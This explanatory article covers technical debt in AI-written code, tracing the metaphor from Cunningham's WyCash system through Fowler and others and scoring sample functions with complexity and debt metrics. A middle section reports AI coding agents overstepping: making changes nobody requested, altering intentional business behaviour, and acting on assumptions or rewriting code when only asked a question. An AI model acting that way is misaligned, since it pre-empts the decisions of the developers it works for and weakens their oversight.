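# Technical debt and the maintainability of AI-written code

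## What technical debt means, and why AI-written code raises the question

Technical debt refers to software design or code choices that save effort now but make later changes harder. The programmer Ward Cunningham compared these choices to a loan in 1992, and engineers still use the comparison to explain to managers why a program that works can be expensive to maintain. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, edit, run and test code over many steps with little human input, have renewed interest in the idea. At some companies AI now writes most of the new code, while people still have to review it, correct it and take responsibility for it.

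Suppose an agent wrote the discount module in a company's billing system eight months ago. The module passes its tests, and no customer has complained. Then a tax rule changes, and the engineer who reviews billing code has to alter the module. She finds the same rounding rule in three places, but two copies round up and the third rounds down. The difference may be a mistake, or it may reflect a contract with one large customer. The colleague who gave the agent the task remembers little beyond asking for discounts on repeat orders, and nobody kept the record of the agent's session, so she can't find out why the code was written this way. She has to either leave the third copy alone or change it without knowing whether a customer depends on it.

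The module is hard to maintain. The international standard ISO 25010, in the 2023 wording reproduced by arc42, an online catalogue of software quality, defines maintainability as a product's capacity to be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft standard on measuring such qualities, divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. In a modular billing system, the engineer could change the discount rule without disturbing the invoices. A reusable rounding rule could serve the refunds program too. Analysable code lets her tell beforehand what a change will affect, modifiable code lets her make the change without breaking anything, and testable code lets her write a test that shows whether the result is right.

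The words "intended maintainers" matter more than they used to because the same file may be easy for an agent to change and hard for a person, or the other way around. Anyone who calls agent-written code maintainable should say whether they mean by people, agents or both.

### Debt, principal and interest

The usual definition of technical debt comes from a 2016 meeting of researchers, practitioners and tool vendors at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) records it as design or implementation constructs "that are expedient in the short term" but "can make future changes more costly or impossible". The report describes the debt as an actual or contingent liability that affects the system's internal qualities, mainly its maintainability and evolvability (how well it can go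 on serving its users as their needs change). For example, three copies of a rounding rule in a billing module are debt rather than a defect if the module still charges the correct amount. Customers notice nothing, but the next person to change the rule has to find all three.

Principal is the work it would take to repair the code today. If merging the three copies and finding out about the odd one would take two days, the principal is two days. Interest is the extra work that each later change takes because nobody has made the repair. If every change to the discounts takes half a day longer than it would in a tidy module, then after four changes the company has done two days of extra work, as much as the repair would have taken, and it still has the repair to do.

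Interest can also spread to new code. The 2016 report separates the slower work and defects that recur when people work in the indebted code from the extra effort of building new software on top of it. If someone writes a refunds module that relies on the discount module's odd rounding, the repair has to cover both modules.

The interest stops when somebody repairs the code, or when the debt ceases to matter, for example because nobody works on that part of the program any more. Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Reframing Technical Debt*, a manifesto from a later Dagstuhl workshop, and conclude that a problem that accrues no interest is not technical debt, even if a tool flags it.

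"Contingent" means that the debt may never cause harm. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which put off a million-dollar upgrade to its CalMail email system because it planned to move to new technology within 12 months. In November 2011 two disks failed in quick succession during a spike in use, and the mail went down. If the system had lasted the year, the university would probably have saved the million dollars. Strictly, the case fits the 2016 definition poorly, because the harm was an outage that users noticed, not a program that was hard to change. People often stretch the term this way, and the 2025 manifesto warns that doing so has caused confusion.

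A code smell is a pattern that does not break the program but makes it harder to understand or change, such as the copied rounding rule or a 400-line function. Refactoring means rearranging code without changing what it does. For example, an engineer could write the rounding rule once and have the other places call it. That is awkward here because the third copy behaves differently, and refactoring would have to preserve the difference. Static analysis is automatic checking of source code without running it. A static analysis tool can list near-identical lines in seconds, but it has no access to the contract that may explain why one of them differs.

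Changes usually enter a shared project through a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. In code review, another developer reads the proposal, asks questions, and either approves it for merging or sends it back. If a reviewer had asked about the rounding when the agent first submitted the module, they might have got an answer, because the record of the session still existed.

### Completion, chat and agents

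AI coding tools have changed so much since 2021 that findings about one kind may not apply to another. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) sort the tools into three generations in *Echoes of AI*, using a scheme from Kim and Yegge.

Code completion came first. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types, based mostly on nearby lines. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes in ordinary language what the code should do, gets back a whole function, and pastes it into the program. Editors such as Cursor and Windsurf have the chat built in. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take a high-level task, then plan, execute, check and revise in a loop until they reach a stopping condition. They retain information across exchanges, use more of the project as context, and operate other development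 tools such as test runners.

Completion, chat and agents differ in how much code accumulates before a person reads it, which matters for maintainability. A developer who uses completion sees each suggestion while accepting it. Chat produces something closer to a whole function at a time. An agent can deliver a pull request that touches dozens of files, and the reviewer may be the first person to look at any of it. An experiment with Copilot users is therefore weak evidence about agents, whether the results are good or bad. Product names can also mislead. Codex was the name of a language model trained on code before OpenAI reused the name for an agent.

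### How much code AI writes

The highest figures come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. As of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By Anthropic's count, the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer stretches.

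Google's share is similar. AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Elsewhere the share is probably lower, though nobody has measured it for the whole industry. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitKraken and GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, studied 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026 and classed a quarter of all commits (saved sets of changes) as AI-assisted. Alongside Google's figure, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey in which respondents put the average at 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

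These figures don't form a single trend because they measure different things. Anthropic and Google each count code inside a single company. GitClear counts commits, which can hold one line or ten thousand. Sonar asked people to estimate, and included code that AI had only "significantly assisted". The figures do support the conclusion that AI now produces a large amount of code that people must later maintain, including most of the new code at a few important companies.

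### Does the metaphor fit, and would the measures notice?

There is a good case that the word "debt" applies to the billing module without adjustment, because the next change takes extra work whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The 2025 manifesto takes this view, holding that teams must manage technical debt however the software was produced, including with AI-assisted tools. It also matters little that nobody at the company decided to take on the debt. Avgeriou and colleagues noted in 2016 that teams often take on debt unintentionally and discover it only during maintenance. *Managing Technical Debt* adds that the person who takes on the debt is frequently not the one who does the extra work, because developers move to other projects before that work appears.

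But some parts of the comparison look weak. A loan gives the borrower something, and when a person writes messy code, the company saves the extra hours that tidy code would have taken. An agent may be able to produce either version in minutes, in which case the messy one saves almost no time. Repayment may also differ. If an agent can refactor the module quickly and safely, the principal is small, and if agents also make all the later changes, the interest in human working time could be close to zero. These are empirical questions, and the answers could differ between a small script and a system with a million lines.

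With AI-written code, the reason for a choice may also be missing. *Managing Technical Debt* observes that most people who look at code they wrote a year ago have to study it to remember why they wrote it that way. They knew the reason once and can often work it out again. In the billing module, perhaps no person ever knew why the third copy rounds down. Refactoring to merge the copies would not supply a reason that nobody recorded, and "principal" may not be a sensible name for what is missing.

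Even if the metaphor fits, the usual measures may not pick up the harm. The draft ISO/IEC standard includes two different kinds of maintainability measure. One is the proportion of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, stays under a chosen threshold. A tool can calculate this from the source code alone. Another compares the time modifications took with the time the team expected, so somebody has to make the modifications first. The timing measure comes much closer to measuring interest. The complexity measure is a proxy, useful only to the extent that complicated code slows people down.

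Researchers mostly measure maintainability through proxies because proxies are easier to measure. Borg and colleagues note that, given long lists of known smells and good detection tools, one can treat maintainability for practical purposes as the absence of smells. That is reasonable for comparing thousands of files, but a tool may flag code that causes no trouble or miss serious problems. According to the 2016 report, the most significant debt in the cases industry had collected came from design trade-offs, which measurements of code quality do not detect. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, the report of the workshop behind the manifesto of the same title, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues criticize "lamp post" research, in which people study code because it is easy to study, while the more serious problems lie in the architecture.

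AI-written code gives another reason to doubt these proxies. Engineers developed them on programs written by people, where a tangled function was often a sign of a hurried or confused author. An agent might write short, neatly named functions that score well but still scatter one business rule across three of them. It might also write code that scores badly but is easy to maintain.

### Why people need to follow the code

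These problems matter even if agents will do the maintenance. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, but a compiler translates a program that people wrote and can read, according to the published rules of a language. The billing module was written from a few words about repeat orders, and nearly everything else that the company has committed itself to, including which way to round, exists only in the code. Tests help, but they check only the cases that somebody thought of, and the module passed its tests. A second agent could explain the odd copy, but the engineer would then need some way to tell whether the explanation was true or just plausible.

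For this reason, Borg and colleagues argue that human developers must, for the foreseeable future, remain able to change source code by hand, wherever it came from. The argument is strongest at companies that develop AI, where agents' code is increasingly used to build further AI systems. Code review is one of the few points at which a person there can notice that an agent has departed from its instructions, through error or otherwise. Someone must then find the responsible code and change it without breaking the rest. Google still has its engineers approve AI-generated code, but an engineer can approve a change without understanding it, and the approval will look the same in the project's history.

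## The WyCash system of 1992 and what the debt metaphor claimed

The debt metaphor comes from a team whose members knew their own code well. In 1992 Ward Cunningham was working at Wyatt Software on WyCASH+, a program for managing investments in "cash" securities, which usually fall due within a year. His short conference report, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), describes a small engineering team in which every member kept at least a general knowledge of all the source code, about four megabytes.

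Buyers and sellers negotiate these securities between themselves, so new types kept appearing and the program had to accommodate them. The team wrote it in Smalltalk, a language that builds programs out of objects, which combine data with the operations on that data. The team could reuse most of the code for an existing type of security when adding a new one, and could revise one part heavily without disturbing the others. According to Cunningham, customers valued this responsiveness at least as much as the product's fit to their current needs.

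The team therefore started from a working prototype instead of designing the whole program in advance. They added to it in small steps and revised or rewrote the mature sections many times. Cunningham called this rework consolidation, and he used the debt comparison to warn about what happens to teams that skip it. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, the time people spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

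Cunningham argued that first-time code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, but that too much of it makes a program impossible to master, so each programmer specializes and the product becomes inflexible. He also used the metaphor to argue against the traditional "waterfall" method, in which a team works out a program in detail before writing any of it. He compared this to paying in full up front, and thought a company in a competitive market did better to borrow.

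### Repayment as learning

C2 Wiki's *What Is An Advancer*, a page by Cunningham on the programmers' website he founded, describes a rewrite at WyCash. Users wanted to get reports on a portfolio as of any date and to enter transactions in any order. The team met both needs with one procedure, which carried a portfolio forward to a new date by working through all the related transactions. The procedure grew so convoluted that Cunningham could find no ordinary way to refactor it. He moved it and all the temporary values it used into a separate object, which the team called an Advancer.

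Nobody had planned the Advancer object. The team's finance experts had never heard of such a thing, and the best name they could offer, DateRange, was inaccurate. But the programmers began to think about new calculations in terms of Advancers, and Cunningham recalls that they wrote less code, faster and with fewer bugs. Many months later, the Advancer also solved a long-standing problem with a few tax reports. The team had been trying to calculate the tax figures from positions, meaning what a portfolio held on a given date, and the results were always close but not quite right. The Advancer already contained the correct figures. Years later, Cunningham worked out that this was because traders cared about what money they had, while the government cared about how they had come to have it.

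He told this story from memory, without the source code, and admitted that he might remember the story better than the code. The story still shows what he meant by repayment. The team had written the first version before they understood the problem, and the new version incorporated something they had since learned about portfolios.

Cunningham explained the metaphor in a video that Schwarz (2024), in *The Debt Metaphor*, dates to 15 February 2009. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he says he had needed to tell his boss why the team kept reworking a product that already worked. He chose a financial analogy because WyCash was financial software. If the program did not match the team's current understanding of its financial objects, the team would keep stumbling over the mismatch, and the lost time would be like interest on a loan. He thought it was a good idea to rush software out to gain experience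 with it, provided that the team later refactored the program to reflect that experience. If a team only adds features and never reorganises the program, he says, the program eventually contains no understanding, all effort goes on interest, and the team makes no progress.

Cunningham also corrected the many bloggers who had taken the metaphor to mean that a team could write code poorly now and do a good job later. "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly," he said. He favoured code that reflected the team's current understanding as well as possible, even if that understanding was partial. A team can repay the debt only if the code was clean to begin with, because programmers who return to it have to see what the team was thinking before they can change it to match what the team thinks now.

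### How the meaning widened

By 2009 other people were using the term for much more than this. In *Technical Debt*, the software consultant Steve McConnell (2007) divided debt into two kinds. A company incurs unintentional debt when a junior programmer writes bad code, when a design turns out to be error-prone, or when it buys another company and only later discovers the state of that company's software. It incurs intentional debt when it decides to favour the present over the future, for example by writing code to keep two databases synchronised because there is no time to merge them before a release.

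McConnell considered only some intentional debt healthy. He compared a large, identifiable shortcut to a car loan, which the borrower can track and manage. Hundreds of small shortcuts, such as vague variable names and missing comments, were more like credit card debt because they add up faster than people expect. He thought they brought no net benefit even within the first development cycle.

McConnell's unintentional debt includes work that is simply bad, which Cunningham had not wanted to count as debt. Robert Martin, a programmer and author, also objected to this broad use. InfoQ's *dissecting technical debt* (2009) quotes Martin as saying that "a mess is always a loss" and reports his advice that a team that has taken on debt should keep its code cleaner than ever, as a family with a large mortgage has to be more careful with money. On this view, a team has debt only if it made a considered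 decision to accept a design that won't last in return for an early benefit.

Martin Fowler, who writes on software design, argued in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (Fowler, 2009) that the dispute over what counts as debt missed the point. Because debt is a metaphor, Fowler wrote, people should ask whether it helps them think and talk about design problems. Fowler's teams had taken over messy programs from others and found the word very useful in discussions with the client's managers. Fowler proposed replacing the boundary between debt and mess with two distinctions, which together make four cases.

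| | Prudent | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | The team ships a design it knows to be weak, after weighing an earlier release against the cost of repair | The team knows how to write clean code but thinks it cannot afford the time |
| **Inadvertent** | A good team realises, perhaps after a year, what the design should have been | The team does not know good design practice and does not notice the debt it is running up |

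Fowler considers inadvertent but prudent debt inevitable even for excellent designers, because people learn about a problem by programming it. Cunningham described this kind of debt in the video, and the Advancer fits it well. Fowler admitted that he could not think of any financial loan that a borrower takes out both prudently and unknowingly, which would make this debt hard to explain to managers.

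The term has kept spreading, and Schwarz applies to it Fowler's phrase "semantic diffusion", meaning that a word loses its definition as more people use it. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 academic and informal sources on technical debt in programming with language models. Besides the familiar debt in code, design and documentation, it identified newer concerns about rapid integration and the provenance of code. These may be real problems, but a 2026 paper may use "debt" for problems that nobody took on in exchange for faster development.

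### Where the comparison with a loan breaks down

Fowler (2019) gives a small example in *Technical Debt*. A new feature would take four days in a clearly structured program but takes six in a confusing one, so the interest is two days. Cleaning up the structure would take five days. For a single feature, cleaning up first isn't worthwhile, because the team would spend nine days instead of six. For three such features, the team would spend 17 days if it cleaned up first and 18 if it did not.

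Fowler doubts that anyone can supply the numbers for that calculation, because a team's estimates of how long a feature would take in a tidier program, and how long the tidying would take, are not very accurate. He also notes that a lender charges interest as time passes, whereas a software team incurs interest only when it changes the code. A team can therefore leave ugly code alone if nobody touches it, but should not tolerate ugly code that changes every week. It follows that a tool that makes people change a program more often will increase the interest, even if the code is no worse than before.

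Fowler's more serious complaint is that the metaphor can lead teams to neglect quality. A manager who hears "debt" may imagine years of modest payments, as with a mortgage. According to Fowler, messy code starts to delay the very features the team was hurrying to deliver, and within weeks rather than months the team is working more slowly than if it had taken care. Teams that borrow for speed therefore often finish later than they otherwise would have. This is his judgement as an experienced practitioner, and he cites no measurements for it.

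Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, gives the fullest defence in *Tech debt metaphor maximalism* (2023). Pennarun argues that critics either do not take the metaphor far enough or do not understand financial debt. Borrowing at 20% for a trip to Disneyland wastes money. Borrowing $500,000 at the same rate for a machine that brings in another $1 million a year is sensible, because the interest is only $100,000 a year. Similarly, a company that ships a feature without tests gets revenue and customer feedback sooner, but each later change takes longer until someone writes the tests. If the tests come too late, the company loses more than it gained.

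For managers who think of debt as a mild burden, Pennarun suggests also borrowing the terms finance uses for ruin. He compares the time a team spends on overhead with the time it spends on new features, much as a bank compares a customer's interest payments with income. A team whose overhead takes all its time makes no progress, and a team that goes past that point falls further and further behind. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) recommended the essay and values the metaphor because it implies that some debt is fine if a team is strategic about how much it takes on and how quickly it repays.

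This defence answers the objection that the metaphor makes debt sound harmless. It is weaker on measurement, since Pennarun concedes that technical debt is harder to quantify than financial debt, and his advice depends on knowing roughly what the interest is. The difference in timing seems minor, because a charge for each use is still a charge, and Fowler himself keeps the metaphor because it helps him decide what to clean up. Researchers have kept it for a similar reason. Avgeriou and colleagues credit it with shaping how industry and academia think about trading early value against later cost.

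### Six claims

The debt metaphor, as people now use it, combines six claims, and no single author made all of them. Some of the claims could be true of a piece of code without the others.

1. **There is a gain now.** Cunningham's team got working software to customers sooner and learned from its use. McConnell denies that the small, credit-card kind of shortcut brings any such gain.
2. **Someone chooses the loan.** Martin requires this, and McConnell's intentional debt assumes it. The WyCash team chose to ship before they fully understood the problem, although they could not have chosen the particular flaws they found later.
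3. **The principal can be stated.** One organisation that McConnell worked with entered every shortcut in its defect tracker, with the tasks needed to undo it and an estimate of the effort, and treated anything older than 90 days as critical. Fowler would accept such a list but would not put much trust in the estimates.
4. **Interest is charged on later changes.** Cunningham, McConnell, Fowler and Pennarun all agree that the debt slows down later work.
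5. **The debt can be repaid.** Cunningham's means of repayment was a prompt rewrite, which he thought objects made affordable. McConnell adds a way out that no bank offers, since retiring a system cancels all of its debt.
6. **Repayment puts the authors' understanding into the code.** This was Cunningham's main point in 2009, and it is the claim that later definitions most often leave out.

When agents do the maintenance, a program can keep working without any person's understanding going into it. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describe agents that add new logic on top of old structure instead of reorganising it, which is the habit Cunningham warned about. When some of these developers can't follow the code behind a bug, they hand the bug back to an agent and then run the tests. Storey (2026) warns in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that the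 reasons behind a design may be impossible to recover later.

### Who borrows when an agent takes the shortcut?

The claim that someone chooses the loan is the easiest to test against agents, because programmers often leave written evidence of their choices. A programmer who knows that code is unfinished may say so in a comment beside it, typically starting with "TODO". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. When a person writes the comment, it is usually clear who took on the debt. Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, searched 6,540 code comments that mention AI tools and found 81 in which developers also admitted debt. The largest group, 33 comments, concerned design, such as a note that some Copilot code needed refactoring. Another 17 concerned testing, including "TODO: test this Copilot generated code", whose writer knew that the code was untested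 and kept it anyway.

AI coding agents also write comments that admit technical debt. *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026) analysed 525 of these comments from AIDev, a dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and sorted them into 34 topics in 10 categories. Most concerned requirements or design, as people's comments often do, but some topics were more specific to agents, including infrastructure, dependencies on other software, and how to interpret a requirement in the developer's prompt. The agents' comments were slightly more technical in detail than people's. Both agents and people often described a problem without explaining clearly how to resolve it.

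Agents therefore label their shortcuts at least some of the time. *Agents and Acquiring Debt*, a commentary by willowbl00 and Henderson (2026), argues that people accept agents' debt without having agreed to it and that nothing even brings it to their attention. The comments count against the second claim, but they can't show how much of the debt goes unmentioned, because a collection of comments leaves out the shortcuts agents take without writing one. Nor does a "TODO" prove that the agent weighed the work saved now against the work added later. Language models learn from code full of such comments and may reproduce the form without any comparable deliberation.

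Even an accurate label does not mean that anyone agreed to the shortcut. Suppose the agent in the billing example had written "TODO: confirm rounding direction" above the third copy of the rule. The comment would have helped the engineer a great deal eight months later, but the company would have decided to postpone the question only if somebody had read the comment before the merge and accepted the delay.

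In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. All 20 said that AI had made changes they had not requested. One had asked for a simple function and received an entire class with unnecessary file operations. Another found that the AI had built subscription tiers without asking what the free tier should include, and a third that it had altered intentional business-specific behaviour. The interviewers had asked for an example of an agent exceeding its instructions, so the unanimous answer does not show how often this happens. In the survey, 49.6% said they had noticed temporary workarounds in AI-generated code. The participants were volunteers describing their own experience, and the researchers could not check the incidents.

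A person who delegates a task to AI sometimes chooses the debt along with it. One of the survey respondents pushed AI-generated code without any review because of a deadline, and an interviewee described a rushed project whose developers supplied too little documentation and left the implementation decisions to AI. These people knew roughly what they were risking and wanted the speed, so their debt is deliberate in Fowler's sense, and probably reckless. But someone who asks for discounts on repeat orders and gets three copies of a rounding rule did not choose that debt. Their position is closer to that of the company in McConnell's example, which buys another company and finds the debt afterwards.

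The person might be able to take the decision back by writing better instructions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot of 76 paired scenarios in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. This shows that an agent can keep to a written boundary, which is easier than working out an unwritten one. But most shortcuts are a different problem. All three copies of the rounding rule are inside the discount module, where the agent had permission to work, so a list of forbidden files would not have prevented any of them.

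Pausing to ask might help more. In a survey of developers who work with agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 57% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The direction of rounding is that sort of ambiguity. Yet 11 of the 20 interviewees in Bangladesh said that AI sometimes went ahead on assumptions when requirements were unclear. An agent can pre-empt a decision even when the developer has only asked a question. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a developer asks why a function is slow. If the agent rewrites the function, the developer loses the chance to decide whether the diagnosis is right and the repair worth making.

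The second claim therefore holds for only some agent-written code, depending on what the person who accepted it knew at the time. Fowler's quadrant does not handle this well, because it assumes that the team that owes the debt also wrote the code. An agent's comment may describe a workaround as temporary, which makes the debt look deliberate even if nobody at the company knows about it. For labelled workarounds, a team could adopt the practice McConnell described and refuse to merge an agent's "TODO" until someone has entered it in the tracker with an estimate of the repair. Since the comments often don't explain clearly how to resolve the problem, a person would have to study the code before estimating the repair, which would take up some of the time the agent had saved.

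## How complexity and debt are measured: two small functions scored

Static analysis tools automatically estimate how long each shortcut would take to repair, and they also score complexity and maintainability. They base these figures on things a computer can count in source code, such as branches, lines, symbols and breaches of coding rules. Working out a few scores by hand is the easiest way to see what affects them.

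### Paths and nesting

Suppose the billing system gives a 10% discount when the customer has ordered before, the order is large and the goods are at full price. A programmer could write that rule in C++ in either of these ways:

```
int nested(bool repeat, bool large, bool fullPrice) {
    int rate = 0;
    if (repeat) {               // +1
        if (large) {            // +2
            if (fullPrice) {    // +3
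                rate = 10;
            }
        }
    }
    return rate;
}

int earlyReturn(bool repeat, bool large, bool fullPrice) {
    if (!repeat) return 0;      // +1
    if (!large) return 0;       // +1
    if (!fullPrice) return 0;   // +1
    return 10;
}
```

Both functions give the same answer for every order. The notes on the right show what each line adds to cognitive complexity.

Both functions have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Thomas McCabe introduced this measure in 1976. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the documentation for the analysis tool SonarQube, defines it as 1 plus the number of conditional branches, and each function has three `if` statements. The score is also the smallest number of tests that cover the whole function. Here the four tests are a new customer, a repeat customer with a small order, a large repeat order of sale goods, and an order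 that qualifies.

Campbell (2021), in the SonarSource white paper *Cognitive Complexity*, points out that functions with equal cyclomatic complexity can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. Campbell's alternative measure adds 1 for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as an `if` or a loop, and 1 more for each level of nesting around that break. It ignores features that condense several lines into one readable line.

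In the first function, the outer `if` breaks the flow and adds 1. The second `if` adds 2, 1 for the break and 1 because it sits inside another `if`. The third adds 3 because it sits inside two others, so the total is 6. In the second function, every `if` is at the top level and adds 1, so the total is 3. The early returns add nothing, because Campbell holds that leaving a function early often makes it clearer. A reader of the second function can forget about new customers after the first line, instead of having to keep all three conditions in mind until the brackets close, as in the first.

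Small changes in style also affect the cognitive score. An `else` adds 1 however deeply it is nested, so the nested function would score 9 if each `if` had one. If a programmer instead put all three conditions on one line, as `if (repeat && large && fullPrice) return 10;`, the function would score 2, one for the `if` and one for the unbroken run of `&&`. SonarQube's cyclomatic count for C++ includes each `&&`, so the cyclomatic score is still 4 for all of these versions.

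Campbell says these weights come from programmers' intuition, not from a mathematical model. Nothing proves that an `if` at the third level is three times as hard to follow as one at the first. As early evidence for the measure, SonarSource reported a 77% acceptance rate across 22 open-source projects, judged by whether developers fixed the code that scored badly. But developers may fix code because a tool flags it, whether or not anyone had trouble reading it.

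*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports a better test. It combines data from ten earlier experiments in which people tried to understand 427 pieces of code, and compares about 24,000 human evaluations with the cognitive scores. People took longer to understand code with higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also rated such code as harder to understand, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.29. The correlation with the share of comprehension questions they answered wrongly was only 0.13, and in some experiments people did better on the code with higher scores.

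The researchers suggest that people made up for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, cognitive complexity is a fair guide to how long code takes to read, but a poor one to whether the reader understands it correctly. The experiments also used short snippets, with tasks such as working out what the code would print. An engineer who has to find out how a discount affects invoices and refunds faces a different problem, which the two functions above don't present either.

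### The Maintainability Index

Halstead volume measures length by counting symbols instead of lines. The symbols are operators, such as `=` and `+`, and operands, such as variable names and numbers. If a piece of code contains *N* symbols in total and *n* different ones, its volume is

*V* = *N* × log₂ *n*

The line `total = price + tax` has two operators and three operands, all different, so *N* and *n* are both 5 and the volume is about 11.6. NDepend's *Maintainability Index*, an article from a company that sells code analysis software, works through a function that tests for leap years. The function has 22 symbols, 12 of them different, and a volume of about 79. The article adds that "on its own that number means almost nothing".

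The volume matters mainly as an ingredient of the Maintainability Index, which Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced in 1992. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives the version that most people meet today:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

Here CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is the number of lines of code, and ln is the natural logarithm. A higher index means more maintainable code. The table compares a short function with one that has three times the lines of code, three times the cyclomatic complexity and four times the volume.

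| | Short function | Long function | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead volume | 200 | 800 | 7.2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Lines of code | 12 | 36 | 17.8 |
| **Maintainability Index** | **102** | **75** | **26.8** |

For the short function the sum is 171 − 27.6 − 0.9 − 40.3, or about 102. For the long one it is 171 − 34.8 − 2.8 − 58.1, or about 75. Two thirds of the drop in the score comes from the line count. Most of the rest comes from the volume, which also grows as code gets longer. Tripling the complexity accounts for 7% of the drop.

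The index can therefore respond more to layout than to logic. The function `earlyReturn` occupies six lines. Many teams would put each `return` on its own line between brackets, which makes twelve lines and changes nothing else. In a tool that counts physical lines, the longer layout lowers the index by 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2 points, six times as much as tripling the cyclomatic complexity did.

Microsoft multiplies the index by 100/171 and sets negative values to zero, so that the scale runs from 0 to 100. It colours code green from 20 upwards, yellow from 10 to 19 and red below 10. The two functions in the table score 60 and 44, so both are green. If the longer one grew by the same steps again, to 108 lines with a complexity of 36 and a volume of 3,200, it would score 26 and still be green. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* reports that McCabe had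 suggested a complexity limit of 10 per function. Microsoft explains that it chose cautious thresholds so that a red mark would almost certainly mean a real problem, but this means a team can learn very little from a green one.

*Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* (van Deursen, 2014) traces the constants in the formula to a set of Hewlett-Packard programs from the late 1980s, written in C and Pascal and between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long. Hewlett-Packard engineers rated each program's maintainability from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister calculated 40 metrics and used statistical regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. The 16.2 in front of the line count was therefore fitted to some engineers' opinions of a few small programs. Tool vendors later applied the same constants to other languages without recalibrating them.

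Van Deursen also objects that the index works from averages. Suppose a program has 99 functions with a complexity of 2 and one with a complexity of 100. The average is just under 3, which looks excellent, although every difficult change may involve the one complex function. His main complaint, which the table illustrates, is that every ingredient of the index grows with size. He therefore advises developers to look at lines of code, which they can at least understand.

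### Debt in minutes: SQALE and SonarQube

SonarQube goes further than the complexity scores and states a principal. It uses a method called SQALE, in which every coding rule carries an estimate of how long one breach takes to fix. The tool finds the breaches that affect maintainability, adds up the minutes and reports the total as technical debt. It then divides this total by an assumed cost of writing the program:

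debt ratio = repair minutes ÷ (minutes to write one line × number of lines)

By default, SonarSource assumes that one line of code takes 30 minutes to write, though a team can change this figure. SonarSource's *Metric definitions*, an older page, gives 0.06 days, which is 28.8 minutes of an eight-hour day. A technical debt ratio up to 5% earns an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and anything higher an E.

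A program of 10,000 lines with 300 flaws that each need ten minutes to repair has a debt of 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. The assumed time to write the program is 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours, so the ratio is 1% and the program gets an A. If the program and the number of flaws both double in size, the debt rises to 100 hours, but the ratio is still 1% and the grade is still an A. SonarQube also displays the hours, but a team that sets its targets by the letter grade would not react to the increase. At its original size, the program could have 1,500 such flaws and still get an A.

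SonarSource's *SQALE, the ultimate quality model to assess technical debt* describes the denominator as the effort to redevelop the application from scratch. Dividing by it lets a manager compare the effort of repairing a program with that of rewriting it, and compare large programs with small ones. Thirty minutes a line comes to 16 lines in a working day, so the figure has to cover much more than typing. It presumably includes deciding what the program should do, testing it and correcting it.

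The meaning of this denominator is much less clear when an agent writes a line in seconds. At six seconds a line, the 10,000-line program would take 1,000 minutes to write, so the ratio would jump from 1% to 300% and the rating would fall from A to E with no change to the code. If the agent could also repair each flaw 300 times faster than a person, the ratio would drop back to 1%. Neither result helps the manager much, because most of the company's spending on a new version would now go on the time people take to specify it, review it and find out whether it does what customers need. That time does not depend in any simple way on the number of lines.

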